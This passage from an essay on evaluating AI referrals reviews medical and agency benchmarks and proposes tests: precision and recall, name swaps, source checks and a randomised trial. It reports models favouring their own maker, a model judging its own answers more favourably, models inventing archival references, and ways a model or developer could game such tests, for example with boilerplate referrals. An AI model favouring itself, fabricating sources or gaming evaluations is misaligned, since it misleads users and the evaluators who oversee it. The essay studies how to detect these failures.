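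HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to testing referrals. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and several physicians validated 34 of its scoring criteria (*Medmarks*, 2026). One of its seven themes is emergency referrals, where both missing an emergency and escalating needlessly count as mistakes (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 139 conversations in this theme that physicians considered emergencies, 134 that they didn't, and 180 where it depended on further facts. A model handles the knee patient correctly on this theme if it doesn't send her to an emergency department. The theme doesn't cover whether the model should suggest a physiotherapist.

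*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined many of these conversations with cases from four other datasets and sorted them into four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick one of the four levels, it chose too low a level in 7 percent of clear cases. When it replied in its own words and another model judged how urgent the reply sounded, the figure was 26 percent. Models often began with something mild, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to an emergency department only later. A test of referrals therefore has to grade the answer a user would read.

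In Zhu, Liu and colleagues' *TeleMedBench* (2026), models hold a whole consultation with a simulated patient, and their referrals are scored strictly. If the patient needs to see someone in person, "if it doesn't get better, then go" counts as no referral, and graders also check the urgency and the medical department. Models passed this part in 74 to 93 percent of the public cases. A model can score well on referrals and still give bad advice. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the best referral score but said something moderately misleading or potentially harmful in more than half of its consultations.

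### Benchmarks for agency and dependence

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models support users' control over their own lives. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 test messages, 500 for each of six behaviours, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies by deducting points for specific faults. One of the behaviours was leaving important decisions to the user. In those tests, a user asks the model to make a major life choice and promises to act on its answer. Models averaged 39 percent, and they typically hesitated but then recommended a course of action anyway.

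The six behaviours don't include referral, and this one partly conflicts with the candidate rule. An assistant that told the knee patient what it would do and then named a good surgeon to check with might lose points for the recommendation. Asking clarifying questions, another of the six, fits the rule better because an assistant has to learn whether her knee locks before it can judge what a surgeon would add. Models averaged 24 percent on it, though four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 percent.

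HumanAgencyBench uses only one message per test, but pressure can build over a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user talk to each of ten models for up to six turns. In one example, a learner wants the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mentions that enrolment is about to close. Across 48,540 conversations, models showed beneficial behaviours 69 percent of the time when tested for them, and avoided harmful ones 53 percent of the time. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16 percent of the time.

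*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks through people's chat histories for signs that they depend on AI for emotional support. It counts reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy, regardless of how much they use the system. Exclusive reliance is close to having a sole source, but a chat history may not show who else the user talks to.

Researchers have examined referrals most closely in conversations about suicide and self-harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that general-purpose models referred users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis help in 82.9 percent of trials, while companion apps did so in 5.4 percent. In *DistressBench* (2026), which uses conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, even the strongest model failed to direct the user to help in 15.9 percent of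 the crises it recognised. A referral is nearly always right in such conversations, so these tests can't show whether an assistant would leave one out when it isn't needed.

### Measuring precision and recall

A fuller evaluation would check whether the assistant refers users to other sources at the right times, whether it favours its maker, whether the sources it names are good, and whether users end up better off.

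To assess the timing of referrals, testers could decide which of 1,000 conversations warrant a referral. Suppose 200 do, and the assistant makes 400 referrals.

| | Referral warranted | Referral not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant refers** | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| **Assistant doesn't refer** | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of warranted referrals that the assistant makes, here 160 of 200, or 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of its referrals that are warranted, here 160 of 400, or 40 percent. Missed and needless referrals rarely do equal harm. If each missed referral costs a user $500 on average and each needless one costs $20, the 40 missed referrals cost $20,000 and the 240 needless ones cost $4,800. In that case, the assistant should refer more readily, even if its precision falls somewhat.

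Precision or recall is easy to raise on its own. An assistant that ends every answer with "see a professional" has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of 20 percent. One that refers users only for chest pain and similar emergencies may reach a precision of 100 percent while missing nearly everyone else who needs a referral. Testers should therefore report both figures together.

Precision also depends on the mix of conversations. If 500 of the 1,000 conversations warranted a referral and the assistant behaved just as before, it would make 400 warranted referrals and 150 needless ones, raising its precision from 40 to 73 percent. A developer could therefore inflate precision by testing on serious cases. Of the HealthBench conversations that Linzmayer and colleagues could place clearly at one level of urgency, 75 percent were emergencies, so a model could get three-quarters of them right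 by telling everyone to go to hospital. The test conversations should be a random sample of real use, taken with users' permission.

Tests also need to discount boilerplate referrals. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), advice to get immediate medical attention was so common in every model's answers that counting it was uninformative. A referral should count only if it names a source or a kind of person and says what to ask. A developer could still train a model to meet that standard with boilerplate, such as by ending every answer about a joint with the same sentence about an orthopaedic surgeon. To catch this, testers could shuffle the referrals among similar conversations and ask raters to match them up again. If raters can't tell a knee patient's referral from one meant for someone with a sore shoulder, the referral wasn't tailored to that patient.

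The conversations should also continue after the user declines a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) records whether a chatbot that mentions its own limits also explains why the user needs someone else. For the knee patient, testers would mark the assistant down for repeating a referral she had declined, unless she had mentioned something new, such as a fever.

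### Who should label the conversations

The developer shouldn't decide which referrals are warranted, because it could label only the obvious cases as warranted and then report excellent recall. Doctors know what an examination might reveal, but they often disagree. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases, and on 217 of them the ratings differed too much to give a reliable label. Those physicians judged only urgency, which is easier than judging whether a second opinion is worth a month of pain and a $300 fee that doctors don't pay themselves.

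A reasonable panel would include independent doctors, who could estimate how likely the other source is to catch a mistake, and patients, who could say how much of a burden the appointment would be. For financial or legal questions, the experts would come from those fields. Where the panel disagrees sharply, testers should report the case separately rather than count either response as an error.

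The labels also depend on how accurate the assistant is. If a new version makes half as many mistakes about knees, some of the 200 referrals will no longer be worth making, and an assistant that still makes them all refers too often. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a system that sends a question to a person only if it belongs to a type on which people clearly outperform the AI. Testers could similarly replace some of the opinion in the labels with measurement by giving an assistant and a physiotherapist the same cases with known answers. If the physiotherapist corrects enough of the assistant's mistakes to justify the fee, cases of that kind warrant a referral.

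AI models can help apply the labels to thousands of conversations. In HumanAgencyBench, o3's scores were closer to the average human rating than individual raters' scores were to the other raters' average. But the model applying the labels should come from a different company from the one that made the assistant being tested. Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate a set of answers that included its own, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured those.

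### Swapping the names

The second part tests for favouritism. Suppose the patient asks ChatGPT whether to use ChatGPT or Claude for questions about her knee, and pastes in two sets of test results. ChatGPT has the better results in half of the conversations. In the other half, testers swap the two names and change nothing else. If ChatGPT recommends itself 95 percent of the time when it has the better results, but recommends Claude only 75 percent of the time when Claude has them, the gap is 20 percentage points.

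Some of that gap may come from fame. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. None of the models ever recommended an invented brand. ChatGPT is better known than Claude, so testers should put the same conversations to a model from a third company. If Gemini favours ChatGPT by 12 points, only the remaining 8 look like loyalty to OpenAI.

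Testers can also change which model the assistant is told it is. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, its average rating was 4.61 for a chatbot built on GPT and 4.36 for the same chatbot built on Claude. When they told it that it was Claude, it rated the Claude version higher, at 4.66 compared with 4.50 for GPT. The differences were small, and only the names had changed.

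The result of the swap may depend on where testers run it. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched good words with GPT and bad words with Claude about 90 percent of the time. Through the API, which programmers use, the figure was 51 percent, no better than chance, apparently because the model had no information there about its identity. A developer could therefore look impartial if outsiders tested only the API version.

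An assistant could also pass by refusing to choose, since "it depends on your needs" produces no gap. Testers should count such answers as failures when one product is plainly better. Some of the cases should favour the developer's own product, so that an assistant trained to praise every rival fails as well. Even then, the swap only tests what happens when users ask for a comparison. To find out whether an assistant leaves out a useful rival, testers would have to compare how often it mentions that rival unprompted with how often other companies' assistants do.

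### Checking the sources

A well-timed referral can still point to a source that doesn't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps large historical archives, has warned that AI chatbots "may generate incorrect or fabricated archival references." LLRX's *The Librarian as a Trusted (Human) Assistant* quotes the notice, in which the organisation adds that a missing reference doesn't mean it is withholding information. An invented source wastes the user's time and can make her distrust a real one. Archive staff also have to search for the document, and as Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia put it, "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

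Testers should therefore begin by looking up every document, clinic and person an assistant names. For documents, LLRX recommends two more checks from the writer Hana Lee Goldin: whether the document supports the AI's claim, and whether the AI has put it in the right context, since a real paper might defend a theory that most experts reject. Similarly, testers should check whether a named surgeon treats this kind of tear.

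The user also has to be able to reach the source. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) points out that HealthBench can reward a model for giving an American or Russian hotline number, which is useless to someone in Japan. For the knee patient, testers could phone the clinic and ask about the price and the earliest available appointment.

The last check is whether the source makes different mistakes from the assistant. Testers could collect questions the assistant got wrong and count how many the source gets right. Six out of ten would make the source valuable. If it gets none right, it adds almost nothing to the effective number of advisors, however good its reputation. When the source is a document, testers could also check whether the assistant had already used it in its answer.

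Suppose an assistant names 100 sources, of which 95 exist, 80 of those fit the question, 60 of those are within the user's reach, and 25 of those correct a fair share of the assistant's mistakes. Only those 25 are much use as a check on the assistant, but a developer that tested only for invented sources could report a score of 95 percent. An assistant that named the same famous medical website every time would pass every test except the last, because the site exists, is free and covers most conditions. Testers should score only the first source an assistant lists, so that it can't gain by naming ten in the hope that one is good.

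### Running a randomised trial

Only an experiment with users can show whether referrals improve people's decisions enough to justify the trouble. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) ran a simple version in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*. Participants asked voice assistants about medical problems on which the assistants were known to give potentially harmful advice. A randomly chosen group also got a message telling them not to act before talking to a physician. Reis and colleagues report that people who heard the message were significantly more likely to contact a professional, but they also cite research in which disclaimers made little difference. Bickmore and colleagues asked participants what they would do, which may differ from what they would have done if they had been ill and had to pay for care.

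To test the candidate rule, the company could randomly assign the user to one of three groups whenever the assistant decides to make a referral. One group would see the answer alone, another would see it with a standard line about consulting a professional, and the third would see it with the specific referral. Comparing the last two groups would show whether naming a source and a question helps. The trial would exclude emergencies, because nobody should withhold advice to call an ambulance.

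Assigning users to groups only when a referral comes up keeps the trial to a manageable size. If specific referrals raise the share of good decisions from 90 to 93 percent, researchers need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they assigned all users, and only one in five conversations led to a referral, the average improvement would shrink to 0.6 percentage points and each group would need about 38,000 people.

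Researchers know the right answer in invented cases, so they can count how many mistakes a referral corrects and how many right answers it leads people to abandon. They can't do this with real patients whose right answer is unknown, but they can compare the groups' average recovery after a year. They should also record fees, time off work, extra scans and days of delay. If good decisions rise by three percentage points and the right choice is worth $50,000 more than the wrong one, the referral is worth $1,500 to the average user, so it is worthwhile only if it costs her less than that.

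A company could bias the trial by giving the first group unusually poor answers, or by ending it before the bills arrive. It could also compare only the people who followed the referral with those who never saw one, which would be misleading because people who follow referrals may be more careful in general. The researchers should be independent of the company, publish their plan in advance, and analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. The trial should also include people who can't easily see a doctor, because a referral that helps someone with good insurance may only delay treatment for someone without it.
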